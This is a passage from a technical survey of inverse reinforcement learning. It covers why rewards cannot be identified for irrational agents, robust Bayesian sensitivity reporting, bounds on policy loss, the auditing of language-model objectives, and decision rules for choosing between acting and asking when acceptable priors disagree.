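*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends this problem to every possible kind of irrationality. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that maps each reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and mistaken beliefs. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The paper makes the analyst's task as easy as possible by assuming that the analyst knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so further observation would add nothing.

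They then prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any R and π, a planner that returns π whatever the reward makes the two compatible. The feasible set therefore contains every reward function the analyst is willing to consider. In robust Bayesian terms, if the class contains all joint priors on planner and reward, the posterior probability of any hypothesis about the reward ranges from 0 to 1. This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity that remains when the behaviour model is known, because new environments don't reduce it.

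An assistant cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem from Everitt and colleagues (2017), which states that whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. At the fork between path and grass, with rewards between −1 and 1, the worst regret is 2, and an assistant that chooses by coin toss can still have an average regret of 1.

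### Why preferring simple explanations may not help

An analyst would normally rule out strange explanations by giving simpler ones more prior weight. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. A standard simplicity prior halves a pair's weight for each extra bit in the length of that program.

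They construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For someone who always takes the path, the pairs are as follows:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the person's policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for taking the path, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for taking the path, 0 for anything else |

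An assistant that adopted the zero reward would have no reason to do anything. The greedy pair's reward would make it copy the person, including their mistakes, and the anti-greedy pair's reward would make it avoid whatever the person does. The greedy pair's reward is also the average that Lazzati and Metelli's formula gives for a demonstrator who never errs.

The argument that simplicity favours these pairs has three steps:

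1. Any compatible pair yields the policy once we apply its planner to its reward function, which takes one short instruction. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few short instructions, so it is close to the simplest pair possible.
3. A reasonable pair, meaning one that agrees with human judgements about what the person wants and where they go wrong, is considerably more complex.

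Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first two steps for programming languages that can express these instructions briefly. They also prove that reversing the signs in a reasonable pair, which gives an anti-rational planner and the opposite rewards, adds little complexity.

They offer the third step as a conjecture. Their main reason is that a reasonable pair specifies how far each choice falls short of the best one. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to contain all such details, whereas under the indifferent and greedy pairs the person never makes a mistake. People in different cultures also judge differently what counts as a mistake, and one person may change their answer when the question is reworded. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way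 to derive preferences from behaviour, without success.

The reasonable pair is complex for these reasons, but human behaviour is complex too. Suppose that the shortest program reproducing someone's behaviour stores what they want and then applies their habits and biases. Every degenerate pair needs a copy of the policy, so it would contain that program plus a little more. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest. Nobody has disproved this supposition, but nobody has found such a program either.

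Differences of a few bits also matter more than "comparable complexity" suggests. The prior weight of 0.1 on anti-rational people in the garden corresponds to a description about 3.2 bits longer than the ordinary one. With ten extra bits, the prior odds would be 1,024 to one, and the probability of "A or B" could rise to 0.9995. A simplicity prior might therefore give the reversed pair very little weight. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, which the analyst can't choose using the data, and some languages would make the reversed pair shorter.

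Other measures of simplicity don't avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the indifferent pair stays near minimum complexity even when running time is counted along with length, because its planner runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's favours the greedy planner. Even if the two must be about equally complex, a planner that is indifferent in some states and greedy in others might meet the requirement.

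### Measuring simplicity against what people already know

An analyst could choose a language with short names for concepts such as "wanting", "forgetting" and "temptation", or measure complexity given a library of psychology research. A reasonable description of a person might then be much shorter than a full list of their actions. This is probably closer to how people understand one another. But the inference would no longer rely on simplicity alone, because the library already contains conclusions about which behaviours are mistakes.

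People do often agree about what others want. For example, nobody concludes that someone who walks into a glass door wanted to hit it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions beyond simplicity, which they call normative assumptions. These may be enough to exclude the anti-rational planner, which would restore the original result for path and grass in the garden example. They are less helpful for distinguishing a bias from a preference when both are plausible and predict the same choice.

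Armstrong gives an example in *toy model of preference bias and extra information*. A buyer bids for milk chocolate, described as "sweet", or dark chocolate, described as "sour", just after the auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0. The bids are:

| Number mentioned | Milk ("sweet") | Dark ("sour") |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

The buyer may prefer milk chocolate and be biased by the number. Or they may prefer dark chocolate, but the pleasant word "sweet" and the unpleasant word "sour" distort their bids. They may also enjoy naming a price close to the last number they heard, in which case the number isn't biasing them. Armstrong lists six combinations of bias and preference that produce exactly these bids. Someone buying the chocolate as a present would have to choose between these combinations.

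A further experiment could let the buyer choose the number. A buyer who enjoys naming nearby prices might choose 0 to pay less for the chocolate. One who knows that numbers bias them might choose the price they would otherwise have bid. But this test assumes that the buyer wants to keep their money and can recognise the bias. Without those assumptions, we can explain either result by adding another reward.

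Evidence about how the demonstrator reaches a decision can help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls in a poker game against Bob. Either she wants his money and has calculated that her cards are probably better, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confidence that his cards are better. Her calculation would distinguish these explanations, but only if the analyst can identify which part represents the cards and which represents Bob's manner. Identifying those parts in a human brain requires further assumptions.

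*The Specification Trap* (2025) connects the problem to David Hume's argument that facts alone can't establish what ought to be. It considers the reply that an analyst can assume a moral framework and estimate its parameters from data, but objects that representing values as a utility function is already a moral commitment. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite Hume, but the difficulty in the chocolate example is more basic, because the bids would not reveal which chocolate the buyer prefers even if that preference were an ordinary psychological fact.

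### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

An analyst who knows what someone wants in one task can learn how the person plans there and apply that knowledge elsewhere. Suppose an analyst of the garden starts with equal weight on the person being ordinary and being anti-rational. The analyst first watches the person make five choices in another task, where the better option is known to be worth 1 more, and the person chooses it four times. This reduces the weight on anti-rational from 0.5 to 0.047. After the five garden choices, the probability of "A or B" is 0.953, compared with 0.667 without the known task.

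*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea with simulated demonstrators on 14 × 14 grids. Some demonstrators were short-sighted or misjudged the chance of slipping, while others discounted the future in a way that made them change their plans over time. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network as the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with and without first training the planner to imitate an optimal demonstrator. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an optimal planner obtained using the inferred rewards, averaged over all twelve demonstrators.

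| Assumption about the demonstrator | Percentage of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0 |
| Boltzmann | 79.7 |
| Same planner in every task, some rewards known | 89.5 |
| Same planner in every task, close to optimal | 86.4 |
| Same planner in every task, nothing more | 2.6 |

The method in the last row did no better than guessing at inferring rewards, yet it predicted behaviour best. On new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 62.0 per cent for the method with known rewards. Choosing the method that best predicted behaviour would therefore have meant choosing the one with useless rewards. This strongly supports Armstrong and Mindermann's concern in practice, although the network's preference for simple functions isn't the same as a Kolmogorov prior.

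Learning the biases helped most with noisy demonstrators who discounted the future inconsistently and planned around their own future changes of mind. For these demonstrators, the neural planner trained on known rewards achieved 98.8 per cent of the maximum, compared with 74.5 per cent under the Boltzmann assumption. But the neural planner also introduced errors. For the optimal demonstrator, it achieved 86.9 per cent when trained on known rewards, while an exact planning algorithm achieved 98.1 per cent. The exact algorithm also did better for every biased demonstrator who acted without noise, even though it ignored their biases, but it did very badly for some of the noisy ones.

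A demonstrator's bias, if learned correctly, can even make the reward easier to infer. In one example from *Human irrationality*, a rational person near a hole moves away from it whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from their choice which one is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can tell which it is.

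The approach assumes that the person plans the same way in both tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah said that he couldn't formally define "the same planner", because one planner can contain a separate rule for every environment. He relied instead on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions. Starting the network near an optimal planner also acts as a prior, and its strength depends on details such as how long training lasts.

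The analyst must also know the rewards in the first task. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of winning and so should be worth twice as much as one. This fixes the scale of the reward without assuming that people value each extra pound equally. The method still assumes that they want to win and treat probabilities consistently, but misjudging probabilities is one of the biases the analyst might be trying to learn.

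### Pooling tasks and people

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a hierarchical prior to learn from many tasks or people at once. Each demonstrator's reward function comes from a shared distribution, which is unknown and has its own prior. The analyst can therefore use one person's records to help estimate what others are likely to value, without assuming that everyone values the same things. In simulations with 20 tasks, the hierarchical model led to better policies than a model with a single reward function, and its advantage grew with the number of demonstrations. However, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf generated the tasks from the same kind of hierarchical model they were fitting, so the shared structure was certain to exist.

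Pooling records from many visitors doesn't solve the anti-rational problem by itself. If 80 per cent of a thousand visitors favour the path, the analyst learns a lot about how visitors behave, but the records would be the same whether they were ordinary people who mostly prefer the path or anti-rational people who mostly prefer the grass. If the prior gives these two populations equal weight, so does the posterior. Pooling helps more when the analyst knows some visitors' rewards and assumes that the others plan in the same way.

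Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the Boltzmann form awkward to justify, and also propose putting a prior on how far the demonstrator's policy falls short of optimal. The analyst first infers the policy from the record, then gives more weight to reward functions under which that policy loses little. This allows for many kinds of mistake without specifying them, but the result depends on how large a loss the analyst expects. In a simple version of the garden example, the analyst weights each hypothesis by exp(−loss/m), where m is the expected loss. Someone who takes the path 80 per cent of the time loses 0.2 per choice under A or B and 0.8 under C. The probability of "A or B" is 0.999 with m = 0.1 and 0.785 with m = 1. These figures assume that the analyst already knows the policy exactly, so observing more choices would not narrow the gap between them.

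Similar assumptions are necessary when people's choices affect one another. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses records from several groups to infer what people want for themselves and how much they care about others. Its prior assumes that altruism is independent of people's own rewards, which would be a poor assumption if generous people tended to want different things for themselves than less generous people do.

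### Preferences, beliefs and unseen reasons

Econometricians face the same problem when they infer preferences from decisions. Someone may avoid the grass because they value the path more, as in hypothesis A. Or they may value both surfaces equally but believe that the grass carries a 10 per cent chance of a fall that would lower their reward by 10. The expected difference in reward is 1 in both cases, so the Boltzmann probabilities are identical. If the grass is safe, an assistant should still recommend the path to the first person, but the second has no reason to avoid the grass.

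Rawat and Rust explain that dynamic discrete choice models assume people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about what their actions will lead to. The identification theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) fixes the transition probabilities and the discount factor in advance. An analyst who wants to infer beliefs as well must restrict them in some other way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour leaves an agent's model of the world undetermined, and which actions remain possible in a new situation given that uncertainty.

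Econometricians also interpret apparent randomness differently. In the models Rawat and Rust survey, a person can choose the best option every time and still look unpredictable, because they respond to things the analyst doesn't observe. The garden walker's one step onto the grass could have been a slip or an attempt to avoid a puddle on the path. If they were avoiding a puddle, an assistant that treated the step as a slip would direct them into it.

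## What a robust Bayesian report of inferred values would contain

Someone who uses an inferred reward function rarely sees the assumptions behind it. Bajgar and colleagues note that work that has scaled inverse reinforcement learning to real settings generally learns a point estimate, so the user gets one reward function and no sign of how uncertain it is. Bayesian studies usually give one posterior, from one prior and one value of β. For the garden walker, a point estimate would be a list of three rewards, and a posterior would be three probabilities of 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024. Neither would show that further choices between path and grass will never distinguish the first two hypotheses.

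### A bound on what a policy might lose

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report something more useful to a person who has to act. Before a hospital lets a robot lift patients out of bed, it would want to know how much worse the robot's policy might be than the best policy for the demonstrator's true reward function. Brown and Niekum bound this loss in three steps:

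1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior, using a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the absolute values of the reward weights summing to 1. Without a fixed size, doubling the rewards would double every loss.
2. For each reward function, subtract the return of the robot's policy from the return of the best policy.
3. Sort the losses and read off the one near the top that only a fraction 1 − α of the posterior exceeds. In finance, this figure is called the value at risk.

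To allow for sampling error, they go slightly further up the list, to the loss with rank

k = Nα + z √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up,

where z is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 samples and α = 0.95, this is the 961st smallest loss. The formula treats the samples as independent, so the real confidence is lower with the correlated samples that a random walk produces.

In tests on 200 random grids, the 0.95 bound held about 98 per cent of the time. With a single demonstration, the bound exceeded the true loss by 0.94 on average, compared with 142.59 for an earlier bound that uses no prior. In a driving simulation, Brown and Niekum ranked three policies after one demonstration of safe driving. Their bound ranked the safe policy first and one that deliberately hit other cars last. A worst-case bound over every reward function of the permitted size ranked the car-hitting policy above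 the safe one, because it did not account for which reward functions the demonstration made likely.

However, the bound assumes a uniform prior and a fixed β, which Brown and Niekum call the confidence parameter c. They leave other priors to future work. In the grid tests, they drew the true weights at random from the same set that the prior covers, so the tests don't show how the bound performs when the prior is badly wrong. They did vary c. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time, values of c above 1 and up to 10 gave accurate bounds, but with c = 50 the bound was often lower than the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations.

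The garden example shows how abruptly such a bound can change. Suppose the path is closed and the assistant takes the detour to the gravel, with its penalty of 0.3. It loses 0.3 if A is true, nothing if B is true and 1.3 if C is true. With β = 1, C has a posterior probability of 0.024, so the 0.95 value at risk is 0.3. With β = 0.5, C's probability is 0.100 and the value at risk rises to 1.3. A prior that raises the odds of C by a factor of more than 2.11 has the same effect. Watson and Holmes recommend plotting the loss at every quantile, since a single quantile discards much of the information. Such a plot would show the possible loss of 1.3 even at β = 1, but the analyst would still have to redraw it for other priors and values of β.

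### Inferring the objectives of language models

Researchers have recently applied these methods to language models, treating the model's outputs as the demonstrations. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained models to write less toxic text, then tried to recover the objective from pairs of outputs, one from the trained model and one from the original. Their reward function is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. The prior on the weights is a Gaussian centred on zero, with the same variance for every weight, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model with a fixed temperature. The inferred reward ranked the trained model's output higher in 75.2 per cent of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3 per cent for one with 8 billion.

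Their experiments vary the size of the model, the task and the number of rounds of inference, but keep the same form of prior and the same temperature. Checking both assumptions would take little extra work. The temperature parameter and the weights enter the likelihood only as a product, so any prediction about preferences depends on the temperature multiplied by the prior's standard deviation. An analyst could therefore vary just that product.

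Bou and colleagues measure ambiguity by the log-determinant of the posterior covariance, which in their approximation is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. On the 1-billion-parameter model it fell from −196 with one round of inference to −897 with five, although accuracy on pairs was nearly the same (76.0 and 75.2 per cent). They take the fall as evidence that the reward has become better identified, but the sum can fall a lot even if some of the variances don't change. If the variance of one weight drops from 1 to 0.01 and that of another stays at 1, the log-determinant falls by 4.6, though the analyst has learned nothing about the second weight. The ratio of posterior to prior variance for the particular comparisons that matter would be more informative.

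The extra rounds helped. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward inferred after the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing incoherent fragments. Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The variance of the inferred reward was also a good way to detect prompts into which they had inserted irrelevant keywords. These results support using the inferred reward for this task, but we can't tell from them how the posterior would change under another prior.

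*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) repeats its analysis for several values of β. In every case, a measure of the mismatch between the agents' beliefs and actions falls after the agents reason. The scale of the inferred values changes with β, so the check supports the direction of the result rather than its size. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) fits an approximate posterior with a penalty for departing from a tractable prior, while *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a model's objective as a single explicit reward network.

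*Learning from Failures* (2025) reduces ambiguity by giving extra weight to the comparisons it classes as failures, or by assuming a lower temperature for them. It proves that fewer reward functions then fit to within a given loss. This must happen because the change never lowers a reward function's loss, so fewer stay within the same limit. In Bayesian terms, using a lower temperature amounts to assuming that the model's choices were more reliable in those cases. A robust report would list this assumption and show the result without it.

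### What existing reporting standards require

*Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021), which covers Bayesian analyses in general, lists sensitivity analysis as the fifth of six steps. Analysts who use a vague prior should show that other vague priors give similar results. Those who use an informed prior should compare it with a vague one or with a range of differently informed ones, and those who use default settings should vary them. All of them should report whether any decision based on the analysis changes under different priors.

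*Improving Transparency and Replication in Bayesian Statistics* (Depaoli and van de Schoot, 2017) presents the WAMBS checklist, which helps researchers catch common mistakes in Bayesian analyses. Three of its ten points concern the influence of the prior. Analysts should try different priors on variances, compare their results with those from a non-informative prior, and move the settings of their own prior up and down. The teaching slides *Bayes* (van de Schoot and Depaoli, 2023) reproduce an updated version that adds a sensitivity analysis of the likelihood, which in inverse reinforcement learning is the behaviour model.

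Few applied Bayesian studies report a prior sensitivity analysis. *The Importance of Prior Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Statistics* (Depaoli, Winter and Visser, 2020) cites a review of 25 years of psychology in which 16.2 per cent of applied Bayesian studies reported one. Kruschke cites a review of epidemiology in which 66 of 70 articles did not. In *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials*, a review, 11 of 37 studies reported one.

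An analyst of the garden could follow these standards and still mislead readers. Three vague priors that treat A and B alike, and give C a prior probability of 0.2, one third and 0.5, lead to posterior probabilities for A of 0.494, 0.488 and 0.476. These results are close because all three priors split A and B equally. If C stays at one third and that split varies, A's posterior probability can be anything from 0 to 0.976. The standards suit models in which the data inform every parameter at least a little. When part of the reward function is unidentified, the analyst has to deliberately vary the prior on that part.

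### The items of a robust report

The report should first state the class of priors and the set of behaviour models, with a reason for each, because a range means little to a reader who doesn't know what the analyst allowed to vary. It should distinguish the part of the prior that demonstrations can revise from the part they can't. Kruschke also asks for a prior predictive check, which means simulating data from the prior. This would reveal priors that favour certain behaviour by accident, as when the uniform prior favours places with more options. For the behaviour model, the report should cover β, the discount factor, the options the demonstrator had and their beliefs about the environment. It should also name the kinds of demonstrator that the analyst excluded.

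The report should next give differences in return between policies someone might use, or the probability that an action is best, in a named environment. Ranges for raw rewards depend on where the analyst sets zero. So does the percentage change in the estimate, which the WAMBS checklist uses to measure the effect of a prior. For example, the posterior mean reward of gravel in the garden is 0, so a percentage change from it is meaningless.

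The report should give the range of each quantity as the analyst varies one assumption at a time, and again as the assumptions vary together. The separate ranges show which assumption contributes most to the uncertainty. The joint range is needed because the effects of the assumptions can reinforce one another. If only the prior odds are off, by up to a factor of two, the probability that the garden walker prefers path to grass is at least 0.953. If only β varies, between 0.5 and 2, the probability is at least 0.900. If both are wrong at once, it can be as low as 0.818.

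Kruschke's worked example has 27 constants in its prior. Trying three values of each in every combination would take about 7.6 trillion analyses, so Kruschke advises analysts to choose changes that are relevant to theory or that a reasonable sceptic would raise. Local sensitivities, the derivatives of a result with respect to the assumptions, can help them choose. The report should give each derivative beside the margin by which the affected conclusion holds.

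Readers also need to know which conclusions are identified, because a wide range can mean either too few demonstrations or the wrong kind. The analyst can show that a conclusion is unidentified by giving two reward functions that lead to the same policy, where the conclusion is true under one and false under the other. Reward functions A and B show this for the conclusion "values the path itself".

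The report would end with the further observation that would do most to settle each open question. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice for a robot. The robot requests a demonstration in the state where its current policy has the highest value at risk, and stops asking when the value at risk is below a chosen limit in every state. They again use a uniform prior and a fixed c. If c is too high, the robot will underestimate its risk and stop too early, so a cautious version would stop only when the bound was below the limit for every prior and behaviour model in the class.

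### The report for the garden example

The table gives the ranges for the garden walker after the five choices. The gravel row shows the difference in mean reward, which determines whether the detour is worth taking when the path is closed.

| What varies | Prefers path to grass | Values the path itself (A) | Gravel minus grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.976 | 0.488 | 0.464 |
| Prior odds, by up to a factor of 2 | 0.953 to 0.988 | 0.323 to 0.656 | 0.290 to 0.639 |
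| β, from 0.5 to 2 | 0.900 to 0.999 | 0.450 to 0.499 | 0.349 to 0.498 |
| Both of these | 0.818 to 0.999 | 0.290 to 0.666 | 0.161 to 0.665 |
| The split between A and B, without limit | 0.976 | 0 to 0.976 | −0.024 to 0.951 |

If the person is roughly rational, the inference that they prefer path to grass is robust, since the prior odds would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 40 to bring its probability below one half. The inference is more sensitive to the behaviour model. Its probability stays above 0.9 as long as the analyst gives less than about 15 per cent prior weight to the person being anti-rational, but if the analyst gives rationality and anti-rationality equal weight, the five choices provide no evidence about the preference. The inference also assumes that both options were available each time. If sprinklers kept the person off the grass on the four occasions when they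 took the path, the probability falls to 0.424.

Whether the person values the path for itself remains an open question, and almost the whole range comes from how the prior weight is split between A and B. The derivatives are consistent with this. Moving 1 per cent of the prior weight to A raises A's posterior probability by about 0.0075, but the probability of "prefers path to grass" by only 0.0004.

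In the original analysis, the detour is the better route by 0.164. If the odds could be wrong by a factor of 1.92 or more, the detour is no longer better under some acceptable priors. An assistant's owner who can't rule out an error that large should treat the recommendation as provisional.

### Which observation to make next

Suppose the analyst can watch one more choice between two surfaces, with routes of equal length. The table shows the range for A over the ε-contamination class with ε = 0.1, which is currently 0.420 to 0.559. The last column gives the expected information about A under the original prior. One bit is the information gained by learning the answer to a fifty-fifty question.

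| Choice | Range for A after each outcome | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Path or grass | Path: 0.425 to 0.567. Grass: 0.405 to 0.540 | 0.0004 bits |
| Path or gravel | Path: 0.514 to 0.650. Gravel: 0.280 to 0.406 | 0.041 bits |
| Grass or gravel | Grass: 0.559 to 0.686. Gravel: 0.336 to 0.472 | 0.033 bits |

The choice between path and gravel is the most informative about A. The person takes the path 73.1 per cent of the time under A and half the time under B and C. If they take the path, the relative likelihoods of A, B and C become 14.68, 10.04 and 0.50, and A's posterior probability under the original prior rises to 0.582. The contamination formulas then give a new range of 0.514 to 0.650 for that probability.

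Whichever surface the person takes, the whole range ends up on one side of 0.5 but hardly narrows. Its width falls from 0.139 to 0.136 or 0.126, depending on the surface. Narrowing it substantially takes repeated observations. If the person took the path in 29 of 40 such choices, the range would be 0.980 to 0.988.

The range of posterior probabilities for A depends on the class of priors. If the class includes priors that give A no weight, the range will start at 0 after any number of observations. Before seeing anyone step onto the gravel, the analyst should also consider the possibility that a person likes it. Under the three original hypotheses, a step onto the gravel counts in favour of B and C. But if the contamination can include the hypothesis that the person values the path at 1, grass at 0 and gravel at 2, that step raises the hypothesis's highest posterior probability from 0.14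 to 0.23.

For choosing a route when the path is closed, observing a choice between grass and gravel is more useful than observing one between path and gravel. After a choice between path and gravel, the mean reward of gravel exceeds that of grass by 0.378 or 0.599, both above the penalty of 0.3, so the recommendation under the original prior stays the same. After a choice between grass and gravel, the difference is 0.577 if the person takes gravel but 0.289 if they take grass, in which case the assistant should cross the grass. The expected gain from this observation is only about 0.004 for a single trip, so it is worth an effort to collect only if the assistant will use the route often. Villin and colleagues likewise choose environments by how much each one reveals about the parts of the reward that matter for later use, rather than about the reward as a whole.

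### Objections to reporting ranges

An analyst can treat uncertainty about the prior like any other uncertainty, by putting a prior over the class of priors and averaging to get one number. In the garden, an analyst who regards every split between A and B as equally plausible would get 0.488 for A, the same figure as before. Observing choices between path and grass can't change the weights on the splits either, so the second layer of prior is as untestable as the first. An analyst who really holds such a second prior can report the average, and may need it to make a decision, but should give the range beside it for readers who weigh the splits differently.

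*Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (2010) offers a more careful version of this proposal for unidentified models. It recommends using one inclusive "covering" prior that takes in the diversity of opinion, then checking how often the resulting intervals would contain the truth if the true values came from distributions somewhat different from the prior. In the earlier case, where grass could be worth anything from −1 to 0, the 90 per cent interval settled at −0.95 to −0.05. That interval contains the truth for 90 per cent of people if their values are spread evenly, but for nobody if everyone is exactly like A or B. The check therefore reintroduces a form of sensitivity analysis, and the report should include its results too.

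The effort required is a fair concern, since few people can say what class of priors they hold over a hundred rewards. But a density-ratio class needs only one number, k, and the analyst can report the value at which a conclusion fails. The analysis often takes little computation. In the Boltzmann model, Q-values depend on the reward function and not on β, so an analyst who has stored them can reweight the same samples for a nearby β without planning again. Changing the discount factor or the dynamics requires new planning. Existing software covers only part of the work. *bayprior* (2026), an R package, handles elicitation, conflict checks, sensitivity and reporting, but its conflict checks are for families of priors with exact formulas, which the Boltzmann likelihood doesn't generally allow.

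Readers may also ignore the ranges. Computer programs are especially likely to leave them out, because a standard planning algorithm accepts only one reward function. In the last stage of their audit, Bou and colleagues train the language model on the posterior mean alone. Stating the consequence in words helps human readers, for example "take the detour unless you think A is about twice as likely as B". For a program, the designer has to build the range into the rule for choosing actions.

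The most serious objection is that analysts can choose the class of priors that suits them. An analyst can make A look settled by varying only the weight on C, or impossible to settle by letting the split vary without limit. Preregistration limits this. *Multibridge*, which describes software for testing hypotheses about categorical data, recommends fixing both the main prior and the alternatives before seeing the data. Depaoli and colleagues add that analysts should keep their original prior after a sensitivity analysis, and compare replacing it to inventing a hypothesis after the results are known. McElreath, quoted in *Bayesian Data Analysis in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2018), asks analysts to describe every justifiable analysis they tried.

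An analyst can still preregister a convenient class of priors, so letting readers apply their own priors is a stronger safeguard. Kruschke recommends publishing the code and data and, for long computations, the posterior samples. If the analyst also publishes the prior density of each sample, readers can reweight the samples for another prior, as long as the samples cover the reward functions which that prior favours. The statistician Michael Goldstein, quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), describes the sensitivity analysis as "the analysis of the scientific community", because different people will start from different priors.

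## Choosing actions when the acceptable priors disagree

An assistant has to act even when the acceptable priors imply different actions. Suppose it is planning a route for the garden walker after the five recorded choices. The path is open, but a gravel route would save time worth 0.5. Walking on the path is worth 1 under A and 0 under B and C, and walking on gravel is worth 0 under all three. The path's expected return equals the probability of A, and the gravel route's is always 0.5. The path is therefore better exactly when the probability of A is above 0.5.

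The original posterior gives A a probability of 0.488, so the gravel route is better by 0.012. Over the ε-contamination class with ε = 0.1, A's probability ranges from 0.420 to 0.559, and the path's advantage over the gravel route ranges from −0.080 to +0.059. Because the sign of that advantage depends on the prior, two analysts with acceptable priors can recommend different routes without either making a mistake.

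### Rules for a set of priors

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing actions when the acceptable priors disagree. In the names of these rules, Γ stands for the class of priors.

Γ-maximin chooses the option whose lowest expected return over the class is highest. The path's lowest is 0.420 and the gravel route's is 0.5, so the rule chooses gravel. Γ-maximax compares the highest expected returns and chooses the path. Watson and Holmes describe how the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave Γ-maximin a formal basis in 1989, partly to explain the Ellsberg paradox. In this puzzle, people win a prize if they draw a red ball from an urn. Many prefer an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls to one with an unknown mixture, although nothing suggests that the second has fewer red balls.

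Gravel looks safe here only because all three hypotheses give it the same reward. Suppose the contamination can also include a hypothesis that assigns rewards of 1 to the path, 0 to grass and −2 to gravel, and that fits the five choices as well as A does. The gravel route's lowest expected return then falls to 0.220 while the path's stays at 0.420, so Γ-maximin switches to the path.

Under each prior, an option's regret is the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best option's. Γ-minimax regret chooses the option whose largest regret across the priors is smallest. With the original three hypotheses, the rule chooses gravel, whose largest regret is 0.059, compared with 0.080 for the path. If the assistant may randomise, it can reduce the largest regret to 0.034 by taking the path 43 per cent of the time.

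Other rules only remove bad options. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one prior in the class. Maximality removes an option only if some single alternative is better under every prior. Both rules keep the path and the gravel route, but they can differ when there are more options. Suppose a third route is half path and half gravel, saves half the time and has an extra penalty of 0.01. Maximality keeps this route because neither of the others beats it under every prior, but E-admissibility removes it because under each prior at least one of the others is better.

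Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that Γ-maximin, maximality and E-admissibility all reduce to maximising expected utility when there is only one acceptable prior.

### When asking is worth the cost

The assistant could also ask the person which route they prefer. If the answer is always right, the assistant gets a return of 1 when A is true and 0.5 otherwise. If p is the probability of A, the expected return is 0.5 + 0.5p, which exceeds that of the best immediate choice by half of p or half of 1 − p, whichever is smaller. This gain is 0.244 under the original posterior and between 0.210 and 0.250 over the class.

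| Rule | Choice without asking | When the assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| Original prior only | Gravel | Cost below 0.244 |
| Γ-maximin | Gravel | Cost below 0.210 |
| Γ-minimax regret | Gravel | Cost below 0.269 |
| E-admissibility | Either | Must below 0.210, may up to 0.250 |
| Maximality | Either | Must below 0.210, may up to 0.280 |

Under all the rules, the assistant should ask if the cost of asking is below 0.210. At a cost of 0.26, Γ-minimax regret still recommends asking because it limits the loss whichever prior is right, even though for each prior in the class, one of the two routes would be better than asking.

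An assistant that was certain of the person's values would never ask about them if asking carried a penalty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* for a similar game in which messages carry a penalty.

Real answers can also be wrong. If the person answers according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, they name the better route only 62 per cent of the time. An assistant that follows the answer then gains 0.055 under the original posterior and at least 0.021 under any prior in the class, so even a small penalty for asking can outweigh the gain.

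### Caution within a single posterior

Some methods in inverse reinforcement learning already plan cautiously, but they guard against unfavourable reward functions instead of a wrong prior. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, choose the policy that maximises

λ × expected return + (1 − λ) × conditional value at risk.

Conditional value at risk is the average return over the worst 1 − α of the posterior. With λ = 1, the method plans for the posterior mean reward, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend, and with λ = 0 it optimizes only for the worst cases. The user sets λ according to how much risk is acceptable. Finding the policy with the best value at risk, the single quantile used in earlier bounds on policy loss, is NP-hard, but the average beyond that quantile can be optimized with a linear program.

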